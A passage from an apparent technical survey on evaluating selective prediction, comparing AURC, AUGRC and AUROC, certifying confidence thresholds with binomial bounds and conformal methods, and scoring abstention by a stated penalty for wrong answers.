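normalized AURC = (AURC − ideal AURC) / (*r* − ideal AURC)

Normalized AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and, on average, 1 for a random one. One study computed it for 84 image classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a highly accurate network, scored 0.44 with its top-class probability as the confidence score, while the less accurate VGG16 scored 0.18. Tuning EfficientNet's temperature to minimize AURC lowered its score to 0.20. Temperature scaling can therefore improve the ranking considerably in some networks, although it barely did so in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments.

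Error-detection AUROC is the AUROC defined earlier, the probability that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one. It does not measure accuracy. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) warn that it can therefore favor a harmful method. Some ways of producing confidence scores also change the classifier, and a method that made the classifier less accurate by adding easily detected errors could raise its AUROC.

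A high AUROC also can't make up for a lack of right answers. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested eight small language models on diagnosing very rare diseases, and none put the right disease first in more than 4.6% of cases. Stated confidence still reached an AUROC of 0.90 on these diseases with one model, Qwen-32B. But if a model with at most 4.6% accuracy answers a tenth of the cases, at most 46% of its answers can be right, however well its confidence ranks the cases.

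AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, is Traub and colleagues' own proposal. At each coverage, it divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all items instead of the number of answered items. If *W*ₖ is the number of wrong answers among the *k* most confident, then

AUGRC = (*W*₁ + *W*₂ + … + *W*ₙ) / *N*², again summing up to *k* = *N*

For a large test and a system of accuracy *a*, this is close to

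AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

If two items are drawn at random, AUGRC is half the probability that either both answers are wrong or exactly one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. AUGRC adds nothing to AUROC when comparing two confidence scores for the same set of answers. Accuracy is then fixed, so by the formula the score with the higher AUROC always has the lower AUGRC.

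These are the values for the ten-question system, with those for a perfect ranking of its answers and the average for random scores:

| Measure | This system | Perfect ranking | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.189 | 0.113 | 0.400 |
| Excess AURC | 0.076 | 0 | 0.287 |
| Normalized AURC | 0.26 | 0 | 1 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.83 | 1 | 0.50 |
| AUGRC | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

### How much a confident error costs

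AURC and AUGRC differ mainly in how heavily they penalize a confident error. Suppose a system answers five questions and gets one wrong. If the wrong answer is the most confident, the selective risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, and their average is 0.457. The share of all items that are undetected errors is 1/5 at every coverage, so AUGRC is 0.20. Moving the error down the ranking gives:

| Rank of the wrong answer | AURC | AUGRC |
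|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.457 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.157 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.08 |
| 5 (least confident) | 0.040 | 0.04 |

AUGRC falls by 0.04 at each step. AURC falls by 0.20 at the first step and 0.05 at the last. In general, an error at rank *t* adds (*N* − *t* + 1)/*N*² to AUGRC. The formula in Traub and colleagues' appendix has a minus sign before the 1, which can't be right, because an error in last place would then improve the score.

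For large tests, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, prove that AURC is a weighted error rate. If a share *c* of the answers are more confident than a given wrong answer, that error has a weight of −ln *c*. The corresponding weight in AUGRC is 1 − *c*. The table doubles the AUGRC weights so that both sets average 1:

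| Share of answers that are more confident | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC (doubled) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The most confident tenth of the answers carries 33% of the total weight in AURC and 19% in AUGRC.

### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds, and say that only AUGRC meets them all:

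| Requirement | Meaning | Measures that fail it, in their view |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | It responds to both accuracy and ranking | Error-detection AUROC |
| Monotonicity | Improving one of the two, with the other unchanged, improves the measure | AURC and its variants, error-detection AUROC |
| Interpretable ranking | It reflects how many swaps separate the ranking from a perfect one | AURC and its variants |
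| Any confidence score | The score need not be a probability | None of the five |
| Any kind of error | It works when some errors are worse than others | Error-detection AUROC, and in part AURC |

An invented pair of systems shows how AURC can fail the second requirement. Each answers ten questions:

| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the wrong answers | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
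| Error-detection AUROC | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| AUGRC | 0.11 | 0.18 |

C is more accurate and has the higher AUROC, but D has the better AURC. Traub and colleagues found a real case of this on CIFAR-10, where one confidence score had a better AURC than another despite lower accuracy and a lower AUROC. The other score had ranked 4 of its 446 errors near the top, and the images were ambiguous or had wrong labels. A metric that steeply penalises confident errors can therefore mark a system down for mistakes in the test labels.

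Traub and colleagues also compared the two measures on six image datasets, using 13 confidence scores. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which scores were in the top three on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, the score that AURC had penalized heavily rose from eighth place to third. Both rankings were stable when the team resampled the test images, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But in their detailed table, on all six datasets, the score that ranked first by AURC also ranked first, or tied for first, by AUGRC. The choice of measure therefore mattered much less for picking the best method than for comparing the whole field.

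### The case for AURC

In 2022, *A Call to Reflect* recommended AURC as the main measure for this kind of research because it combines accuracy and ranking in one number, with what the paper called a meaningful weighting. The later paper that proposed AUGRC rejects that weighting, although three of the four people who wrote *A Call to Reflect* also worked on it.

The monotonicity argument is weaker than it looks, because it depends on AUROC being the right measure of ranking quality. AURC always improves when a wrong answer becomes right, or when a wrong answer swaps places with a less confident right one. It violates the requirement only if two rankings with the same AUROC must count as equally good, and users may not consider them equal. Someone who needs only the three most confident answers should choose system D, which gets all three right while C gets one wrong, but someone who needs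 five or more should choose C.

A user may also want confident errors to be penalized steeply. For example, a clinic might let a system decide only the clearest 5% of cases and send the rest to doctors. The system's errors at the top of the ranking would then reach patients, but its errors in the middle would not, because doctors would decide those cases.

However, AURC does this more than most users would want. In a test of 10,000 items, more than half of the penalty for getting the most confident answer wrong comes from thresholds at which the system answers 100 items or fewer, and few people would build a system to answer 1% of questions.

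Both areas also normally treat all errors as equally harmful. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an area in which each wrong answer has its own penalty, derived from the judgments of language models. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and GPT-5 only 61%, but GPT-5 scored slightly better on this measure (0.735 against 0.730), in part because it more often declined questions it should have declined. The main comparison used only whether each model had answered or refused, without graded confidence scores, so it gives little evidence of how well the models would do at other thresholds.

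### Who needs a random coverage?

According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), AURC is the expected performance when the target coverage is drawn uniformly at random. With the same draw, AUGRC is the expected share of all items that become undetected errors.

Almost nobody who uses a system faces such a draw. A hospital with enough doctors to review a fifth of its scans needs 80% coverage, so the system's risk at 30% coverage doesn't matter to it. A bank that tolerates at most 1% errors sets the risk first, and that determines the coverage. The closest practical case is an organisation whose capacity for review varies. If it can review between 10% and 30% of cases depending on the day, it can use the average risk between 70% and 90% coverage, but not the average over the full range.

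Drawing the coverage at random makes more sense for researchers who compare confidence scores before anyone has an application in mind, because they have no reason to favour one coverage over another. But treating all coverages alike is also an assumption about future users, and probably a poor one, since half of the draws fall below 50% coverage.

### How precisely a test measures AURC

The AURC of a test sample estimates the AURC over all the items the system might receive. Zhou and Van Landeghem show that the usual formula is slightly biased in general but approaches the true value as the test grows. Their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to √(ln *n* / *n*) for *n* items, a little more slowly than the standard error of an ordinary error rate, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Going from 100 items to 10,000 reduces that standard error tenfold and the bound about sevenfold.

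Most of the difficulty comes from the most confident answers. Weighting an error correctly requires knowing what share of all answers would be more confident, and a sample estimates that share poorly for the few answers at the top. As the test grows, the uncertainty in a typical answer's weight disappears, but the uncertainty in the single most confident answer's weight hardly shrinks.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers and on language models that predict star ratings from Amazon reviews. They split each test set into batches of 8 to 1,024 items, calculated AURC in each batch, and compared the results with AURC on the whole set. The errors shrank steadily as the batches grew. The SELE score, a different approximation that Franc and colleagues had introduced for training, did not improve in this way. It tended to be too low, and doubling it, as they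 had suggested, tended to make it too high.

If confidence scores are unrelated to correctness, the standard error of AURC is about √2 times that of the overall error rate. For a system that is 90% accurate on 1,000 questions, AURC then averages 0.100 with a standard error of about 0.013, so two such systems could easily differ by 0.02 by chance. A benchmark that ranks methods by differences in the third decimal place needs far more than 1,000 items, or at least needs to compare the methods on the same items.

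### Does an area remove the freedom to choose?

A developer who has committed to reporting AURC can't improve the result by searching for a lucky threshold, as they could if they reported one operating point chosen afterwards. But AURC averages over the whole curve, so it can hide the only part a user needs.

Systems A and B from the previous section show how much can go missing. A is right on 90% of questions and has random confidence scores. B is right on 60% and ranks its answers perfectly. With large tests, they compare as follows:

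| Measure (lower is better) | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.100 | 0.094 | B |
| Normalized AURC | 1 | 0 | B |
| AUGRC | 0.050 | 0.080 | A |
| Average risk at coverages above 50% | 0.100 | 0.187 | A |
| Risk at 50% coverage | 10% | 0% | B |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 10% | 25% | A |

B has a slightly better AURC, but it would be a bad choice for the hospital that needs 80% coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes the same problem in one of its experiments, where a method had a good area and did best at 50–70% coverage but did worse than its rival at 80%.

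The table also shows that developers can still choose the summary that favors their system. A developer selling B could report AURC, and one selling A could report AUGRC, and both numbers would be correct. A partial area, which covers only some coverages, gives developers even more choice. Leaving out coverages below 7% is enough to make A better than B on average risk. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications in which some coverages are known to be irrelevant. This is sensible if the developer chooses the range before the test and bases it on the application.

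Researchers have proposed partial areas that discard opposite ends of the curve. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) reports an area that stops at a coverage that depends on the model's own performance, often about 50%, leaving out the high coverages. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) leave out the low coverages because they consider the order of highly confident answers mostly meaningless. They use their area to train models rather than to compare them, but a developer could cite either paper to justify a convenient range.

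*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) shows how an unstated coverage range can affect a published comparison. An earlier paper proposed trusting a model's reasoning if its uncertainty about the final answer fell at every step, and reported a risk-coverage area without stating the range. Cochran compared this yes-or-no signal with a simpler score, the uncertainty at the last step, using four models and two sets of mathematics problems. The simpler score had the better area in seven of the eight combinations over the full curve, and in six when the area stopped at 73.7% coverage. The simpler score still did better in most combinations, but one changed result could have reversed the conclusion of a paper that tested only one model.

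The AURC also depends on how the area is calculated. The ten-question system has an AURC of 0.189 if we average the ten selective risks. If we join the points with straight lines and take the area from 10% to 100% coverage, we get 0.169, or 0.187 after dividing by the width of that range. Albzour and Lam use this last method for every system they compare, which keeps the comparison fair. The differences between methods shrink as tests get larger, but they matter when comparing small studies by different teams. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) adds that the curve may be incomplete near zero coverage, so there may be no agreed coverage at which to start averaging.

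Choosing among areas after the test is still less risky than choosing among thresholds. Only a few areas are in common use, and each uses all or much of the test, so chance inflates the best of them less than it inflates the best of many small groups of confident answers. The greater risk is that evaluators change what they are measuring once they know the results, which a larger test won't correct. Naming the measure, the range and the treatment of ties before the test removes most of this risk, and publishing the curve lets readers calculate the other areas.

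### What recent papers report

AURC is still the usual choice despite the criticism. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls it a popular summary, and most of the recent papers discussed here report it or a variant.

Many papers that report an area also give results at particular coverages, which is the best way to show differences that the area averages out. Abdaljalil and colleagues report AURC with the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, reports AURC, error-detection AUROC and the risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. It also states that tied answers get the average risk they would have in random order, so the order of items in a file can't affect the result.

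Other papers start from a target risk. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which is about identifying molecules from laboratory measurements, reports AURC and the coverage at a given limit on errors. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROC, excess AURC, and how far the test-set risk is from the target after the threshold is tuned to meet it. The coverage and the distance from the target can't be computed from an area alone, because both require choosing a threshold first.

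## Choosing the threshold on held-out data

A deployed system needs one threshold, and its developer usually wants it to meet a target, such as at most 5% errors among the answers given. Developers set the threshold in three ways, which support different claims.

Some set the threshold and report the error rate on the same data, which makes the reported rate too low on average.

Others set the threshold on one set of questions and measure the error rate on another. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* takes the lowest threshold at which at least 75% of the answers given to the validation questions are right, applies it unchanged to the test questions, and reports accuracy and coverage on both. The test accuracy is a fair estimate, but it may fall short of 75%, because a threshold that only just meets the target on one sample often misses it on the next.

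Developers can also add a margin large enough to support a certificate, which states that the true selective risk stays within a limit with a given probability, often 90%. The probability refers to how the threshold-setting set happened to be sampled. At 90%, if many developers each drew their own set and followed the procedure, at most one in ten would get a threshold whose true selective risk exceeds the limit.

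*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* measured how often thresholds set without a margin miss a target coverage, rather than a target error rate. It compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, with target coverages from 70% to 99%. On two-class datasets, the methods reached the target only 40–57% of the time, about as expected without a margin. Most misses were small, and the best method came within two percentage points of the target 98% of the time. Two methods always came within five. A target error rate is harder to hit because fewer items determine the error rate.

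### How a certificate works

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. The developer lists the candidate thresholds.
2. At each candidate, the developer counts the answers and the errors in the threshold-setting set, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true selective risk.
3. To allow for the search, the developer makes every bound stricter, as for a band around the risk-coverage curve. If the whole procedure may fail with probability *δ*, each of the *K* bounds may fail with probability *δ′* = *δ*/*K*.
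4. Among the candidates whose bound is within the limit, the developer picks the one with the largest coverage. If none passes, there is no certificate and the system answers nothing.

The usual bound for right-or-wrong answers is the exact binomial one, named after Clopper and Pearson. It is the error rate at which so few errors would have a probability of exactly *δ′*. The arithmetic is simplest when the system makes no errors. If the true risk were equal to the limit *α*, *k* answers in a row would all be right with probability (1 − *α*)^*k*. The candidate passes if that probability is at most *δ′*, which means

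*k* ≥ ln(1/*δ′*) / ln(1/(1 − *α*))

Zhou and Wang work this out for 200 labelled items and *δ* = 0.1. Each item's score is a possible threshold, so *δ′* is 0.1/200, or 0.0005, and ln(1/*δ′*) is 7.60. For a 10% limit, ln(1/0.9) is 0.1054 and the ratio is 72.1, so the system's 73 most confident answers must all be right. For a 5% limit, ln(1/0.95) is 0.0513 and the ratio is 148.2, so it takes 149. Each error raises the number further:

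| Wrong answers | Answered items needed for a 10% limit | Answered items needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 149 |
| 1 | 96 | 196 |
| 2 | 116 | more than 200 |

The margin is therefore very wide in small samples. If a developer wants to certify a 10% error limit and the system answers all 200 items, it can get at most 7 wrong, a measured error rate of 3.5%. With 2,000 items, the measured rate could be a little over 7%.

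More certainty requires far fewer extra items than a lower error limit. Cutting *δ* from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the minimum number of answered items from 73 to 116, but cutting the limit from 10% to 1% raises it from 73 to 757, more than the 200 available.

A certificate also protects against worthless confidence scores. In the earlier example, the developer with random scores could claim 90% accuracy 42% of the time, but would get a certificate for a 10% error limit at most 10% of the time.

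### Searching fewer thresholds

Dividing *δ* by the number of candidates is wasteful when there are hundreds of them, so researchers have looked for ways to test fewer.

Geifman and El-Yaniv published an early solution for deep networks in 2017. Their algorithm, selection with guaranteed risk, sorts the items by confidence and tests a threshold in the middle. If the bound there is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, which answers more items. Otherwise it tries a higher one. With 5,000 items, this search takes 13 steps, so the algorithm divides *δ* by 13 instead of 5,000.

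They tested it on photographs with *δ* = 0.001, and the error rate on the half of the data not used to set the threshold stayed below the target every time. The margin was sometimes necessary. With a target of 2% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the error rate was 1.2% on the half used to set the threshold and 1.9% on the other half.

However, the bounds in their tables are tighter than their formula gives. With a 1% target on CIFAR-10, the network answered about 3,900 of the 5,000 threshold-setting images and got about 31 wrong. The formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, but the table lists 0.99%. Their headline result was a guaranteed 2% error rate on almost 60% of ImageNet images, where the network could name five candidates for each image. By the same calculation, the guarantee should be about 2.3%.

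Another weakness of the algorithm is that its correction treats the 13 thresholds as fixed, although the search picks each one using labels it has already seen. This is harmless if the true risk never rises as the threshold rises. If the risk goes up and down, the search can end at a threshold that the correction did not account for.

The algorithm also returns the last threshold it tried, even if the bound there is above the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the bound can be far from the target when the scores rank answers badly. This may explain a result in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, which ran the algorithm with 16 of its methods. At the strictest target, one method's error rate was on average about three times the target, even though *δ* was 0.001. That method was also among the worst at ranking. Anyone who uses the algorithm should check that the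 returned bound is below the target, and have the model abstain on every question if it isn't.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this approach. For each candidate threshold, the developer tests the hypothesis that the true risk is above the limit. The P-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the risk were exactly at the limit, and the threshold passes if the P-value is at most *δ*/*K*. With exact binomial P-values, this gives the same answer as comparing the bound with the limit. It also lets developers use any established method for testing many hypotheses at once, and it works even if the risk rises and falls as the threshold changes. All the thresholds that pass are valid together, so the developer can choose among them using the same data.

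One of those established methods, fixed-sequence testing, needs no correction. The developer tests the thresholds in a set order, usually from strictest to most lenient, and stops at the first failure. This can certify a threshold whose true risk is above the limit only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most *δ*. With *δ* = 0.1, the number of error-free answers needed for a 10% limit falls from 73 to 22.

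The order in which thresholds are tested and the starting point must not depend on the labels. A bad starting point can also end the test before any threshold passes. No threshold can pass if the model answers fewer than 22 items, so a sequence that starts with only the most confident answer stops at once. A sequence that starts at 22 answers stops there if any of them is wrong, while one that starts at 38 can continue with one error but not two.

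A developer can also use some of the labels to pick a single threshold and the rest to certify it. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves that the exact bound needs no correction when the threshold is already fixed, and gives a version for a list of thresholds that the developer declares beforehand. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) uses such a list of ten thresholds for language-model reasoning, which lowers the requirement for a 10% limit to 44 answers.

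These are the numbers of error-free answers needed with 200 labelled items and *δ* = 0.1. The last column would need a larger set, and is there to show the effect of the limit:

| Search | *δ′* | 10% limit | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 thresholds | 0.0005 | 73 | 149 | 757 |
| Ten thresholds declared beforehand | 0.01 | 44 | 90 | 459 |
| Binary search (8 steps) | 0.0125 | 42 | 86 | 437 |
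| Fixed sequence, or one threshold already fixed | 0.1 | 22 | 45 | 230 |

Splitting the labels is less of a disadvantage than it seems. Suppose a developer has 200 labelled items and wants to certify a 10% limit on the error rate at about 50% coverage. If the developer searches all 200 thresholds, only one error in 100 answers is allowed. If the developer instead uses 100 items to pick the threshold, the other 100 give about 50 answers, and one error is still allowed, so the measured error rate can be 2% instead of 1%. But the developer can then test only one threshold and has no fallback if it fails.

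### A guarantee that holds on average

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a weaker guarantee, that the risk is within the limit on average over all the threshold-setting sets one might have drawn. Suppose half of these sets lead to a true risk of 1% and the other half to 9%. The average is 5%, so a 5% guarantee on average holds, even though half of the developers end up with a risk of 9%. A certificate with *δ* = 0.1 would rule this out, because it allows at most 10% of the sets to lead to a risk above the limit.

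A guarantee that holds on average may be enough for a company that sets hundreds of thresholds and cares about its total number of errors. A certificate is more useful to a hospital that buys one system, because the hospital relies on a single threshold.

For a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold rises, the developer takes the lowest threshold at which (total loss + 1) / (*n* + 1) is at most *α*, where *n* is the number of labelled items. One such loss is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for every other item, including abstentions. With 200 items and a 5% limit, the rule allows up to nine wrong answers, since 10/201 is just under 5%. But this limits errors as a share of all items, so if the system answered only 20 of the 200 and got nine wrong, it would meet the limit with a selective risk of 45%.

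Selective risk doesn't meet the condition, because raising the threshold can remove a right answer and so increase the risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses of this kind, the average risk can be arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), whose method decides when to trust a checker of written reasoning, therefore uses the exact binomial bound.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the average guarantee to selective risk. The loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and *α* for an abstention, so its average is at most *α* exactly when the selective risk is at most *α*. The guarantee then weakens by an amount that depends on how far the threshold moves when one labelled item is removed. In a test with 1,000 labelled ImageNet images and a target of 90% accuracy, Angelopoulos estimated this amount at about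 0.6 percentage points by resampling the data, but left a proof that such estimates are reliable to future work. Accuracy was very slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above it with one. Learn then Test was much more cautious.

Other recent results have a similar gap. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that the average risk exceeds the limit by at most a constant times √(ln *m* / *n*), for *m* thresholds and *n* items. With 200 of each, the square root alone is 0.16, so the bound is of little use for a 5% limit. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds only as the number of labelled items approaches infinity.

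### An audit of four rules

In June 2026, Zhou and Wang tested how well these guarantees hold. They compared four rules for choosing a threshold. One required the measured error rate to be within the limit. The other three, the certified rules, required an upper bound on the error rate to be within it: Hoeffding's bound, the exact binomial bound, or a newer "betting" bound, which also works for losses other than right or wrong. The certified rules all used *δ* = 0.1 and corrected for every possible threshold.

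The first test used simulated systems with three overall error rates. Each trial set the threshold on 200 items and checked it on 5,000 new ones, and there were 100 trials per setting. The table compares the uncertified rule with the exact bound:

| Overall error rate | Limit | Coverage, uncertified | Trials over the limit, uncertified | Coverage, exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 85% | 49% | 1% |
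| 10% | 10% | 98% | 9% | 55% |
| 30% | 5% | 40% | 73% | 0% |
| 30% | 20% | 83% | 59% | 48% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 70% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% | 54% | 4% |

With a 5% limit, the uncertified rule exceeded the limit in 49–73% of trials. The exact bound never exceeded the limit in any setting, but in the rows with no coverage this was only because the model answered nothing. The betting bound gave slightly less coverage than the exact bound. Hoeffding's bound gave no coverage in eight of the nine settings, because it needs 380 error-free answers for a 10% limit and 1,520 for a 5% limit, and there were only 200 items.

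Real data showed the same pattern. The scores came from a detector of AI-generated images and from systems that detect machine faults from sound. When the items were split at random, the uncertified rule exceeded its limit in 34–52% of the splits for images and 20–68% for machines, while the certified rules did so in at most 2%. With a 20% limit on the image data, the exact bound let the detector answer about 10% of the time. The machine-sound scores barely separated faulty machines from healthy ones, and at that limit the certified rules let the systems answer almost never.

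The certified rules are more cautious than they need to be. They are allowed to fail in up to 10% of trials, but they failed in only four of 6,600 runs on randomly split data. This is partly because a rule that answers nothing can't fail. The correction for 200 thresholds is also stricter than necessary, because the bounds at neighbouring thresholds tend to fail together. Fixed-sequence testing might have recovered some of the lost coverage, but the audit did not include it.

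Zhou and Wang recommend that anyone who reports a risk-controlled system name the bound, give *δ* and explain how they split the data. They also want developers to publish the confidence scores so that others can repeat the analysis.

### When new items differ from the labelled ones

Every certificate assumes that the new items come from the same source as the labelled ones. To test what happens when they don't, Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of items that differed in error rate and in how well the scores worked, set the threshold on three groups, and applied it to the other three. The certified rules broke their limits in 9–30% of trials. The 9% rate occurred with the 5% limit and does not exceed *δ*. With a 10% limit, the exact bound failed in 27% of trials, compared with none when they mixed all six groups in both sets.

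On the real data, the damage depended on which groups were missing from the threshold-setting set. For the image detector, each run left out three of the seven image generators. With a 20% limit, the exact bound never failed when at most one of the three hardest generators was left out, failed in 21% of the runs with two left out, and failed every time with all three left out. For the machine sounds, almost all the failures involved valves, whose faults were the hardest to detect. An average over the labelled groups can hide a hard group, and the bound can then fail when that group makes up more of the new items.

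A cautious fix is to set a separate threshold for every labelled group and use the strictest. With the 10% limit, this reduced the exact bound's failures from 27% to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. With the 20% limit, failures fell from 30% to 7% and coverage fell from 90% to 28%. The fix still offers no guarantee, because an unseen group may be harder than any labelled group.

A confidence threshold may also fail to reject meaningless inputs. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* gave the image classifiers pictures made of random pixels, which a good system should always decline. No method declined all of them on every dataset. On one set of tissue images, most methods answered nearly every random picture. The best method, which measured disagreement within a group of networks, answered 22% of them on average.

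The difference between old and new questions matters even when developers train a language model to judge its own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten open models to predict how likely they were to pick the right option in multiple-choice questions. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards on topics left out of the training.

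But across all ten models, the trained confidence moved from tracking accuracy to tracking consistency as the questions got further from the training data. Consistency here means how strongly the model favoured one option over the others. On arithmetic questions similar to the training questions, one Qwen model's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical specialities it had not trained on, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, so the model was far too confident on questions where it reliably picked the same wrong option.

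These were fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, so larger ones may do better. Still, the finding suggests a threshold certified on familiar questions could exceed its error limit on unfamiliar ones. A new certificate based on labelled questions from the new topic would be valid however poor the confidence scores are. But it might allow very little coverage, because the model's consistent errors would be among its most confident answers.

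In the worst case, no threshold helps. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a language model that runs on users' devices. On factual questions, the model's average stated confidence was 98.8%, and its AUROC was 0.471, no better than chance. A developer could certify this model only for limits that it meets when it answers every question.

### Labels, coverage and expiry

A certificate needs more labels than an ordinary test, especially when the limit is low. Suppose a developer has fixed a threshold at which the true error rate is 0.5%, and wants to certify a 1% limit with *δ* = 0.1. With 1,000 answered items, the system can make at most five errors, so it has only about a 62% chance of passing, even though its error rate is half the limit. With 2,000, it can make at most 13, and the chance rises to about 86%. Once the threshold is fixed, only the answered items need labels, but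 2,000 labels from specialists would still be expensive.

The exact bound also assumes independent items, but ten attempts at one mathematics problem tend to be right or wrong together. *Certified by Abstention* therefore splits its data by problem, so no problem appears in both the threshold-setting set and the test set. This keeps the test fair, but the bound is valid only if items within the threshold-setting set are also independent.

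Developers can also misuse certificates by retesting a system after it fails. A system that breaks the limit has up to a 10% chance of passing each time the developer draws a new set of labels. Over seven attempts, the chance that it passes at least once can reach 52%.

Low coverage is often the larger problem. *When should we trust the annotation?* applied Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, using *δ* = 0.001. The software put the right molecule first for only 13% of the spectra, and the algorithm could certify just a small share of these exact identifications. It did much better with shortlists of 20 candidates: with errors limited to 50%, the software could return a shortlist for up to 87% of the spectra. However, this limit required little improvement, because 52% of the shortlists lacked the right molecule when the software answered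 for every spectrum.

The measured error rate stayed below the limit at every setting on the half of the data kept for evaluation. However, the 17,556 spectra came from only 2,998 molecules. If both halves contained spectra of the same molecules, as they would in a random split, this result is weaker evidence that the error rate would stay below the limit on new molecules.

Failing to certify a threshold can still be useful information. If no threshold passes the exact bound, either the system isn't good enough to meet the limit or the developer has too few labels, and more labels can show which. The uncertified rule would have produced a threshold anyway. When a person handles the cases the system defers, low coverage gives that person more work but leaves no case unanswered. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses certificates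 this way, with the bound covering only the cases the model decides alone.

A certificate also applies to only one model, one way of measuring confidence and one population of questions, and a change in any of these can invalidate it. Even rewording a prompt can change which questions a model answers. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families to rate the same fixed answers again, using prompts that meant the same thing. With a threshold of 0.8, the new wording changed the decision to answer or abstain for 4–9% of the answers. These percentages are rough because the study used only 100 questions, but a few percent of answers can matter a great deal when the limit is 1%.

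A developer who updates the model every month would therefore need to certify it every month. The developer can reuse the old labelled questions if the new answers are easy to grade, but only if nobody used the earlier results to improve the model. A change in the users is harder to notice because the model and its scores can look the same. To detect it, the developer has to keep labelling a random sample of recent answers. With a 1% limit and *δ* = 0.1, each check requires at least 230 answers, and more if any of them is wrong.

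## Stating the penalty for a wrong answer before the test

A certificate needs a limit on the error rate, and someone has to decide whether it should be 1% or 10%. One way to decide is to state how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. This penalty determines the confidence threshold, so a tester who states it before the test also fixes the threshold.

### From a penalty to a threshold

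Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the system has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever *p* is greater than

*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces this rule to work that C. K. Chow published in 1970. The penalty is the number of right answers it takes to make up for one wrong one:

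| Penalty *L* | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |

Testers can write the same rule as a reward for abstaining. Adding *L* to all three scores and dividing by 1 + *L* gives 1 for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, without changing which decision is best.

On a whole test with *N* items, *c* right answers and *i* wrong ones, the average score is

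(*c* − *L* × *i*) / *N* = coverage × (1 − (1 + *L*) × selective risk)

The score is above zero only if selective accuracy is above *t*. Because the formula multiplies by coverage, a system that answers three easy questions out of a hundred and gets them all right scores only 0.03.

The threshold *t* applies to the probability of being right, so it can be compared with a confidence score only if that score is calibrated. In the ten-question example, a penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 0.75. The system then answers five questions and gets four right, for a test score of (4 − 3) / 10, or 0.1. A developer who looked at the results first would move the threshold to 0.90 and report a test score of 0.3. To prevent this, the developer must state the penalty before the test and either take the threshold directly from it or set the threshold on separate data.

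### SimpleQA under three penalties

OpenAI's SimpleQA figures for gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong) and o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) give these scores per 100 questions:

| Penalty | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 |

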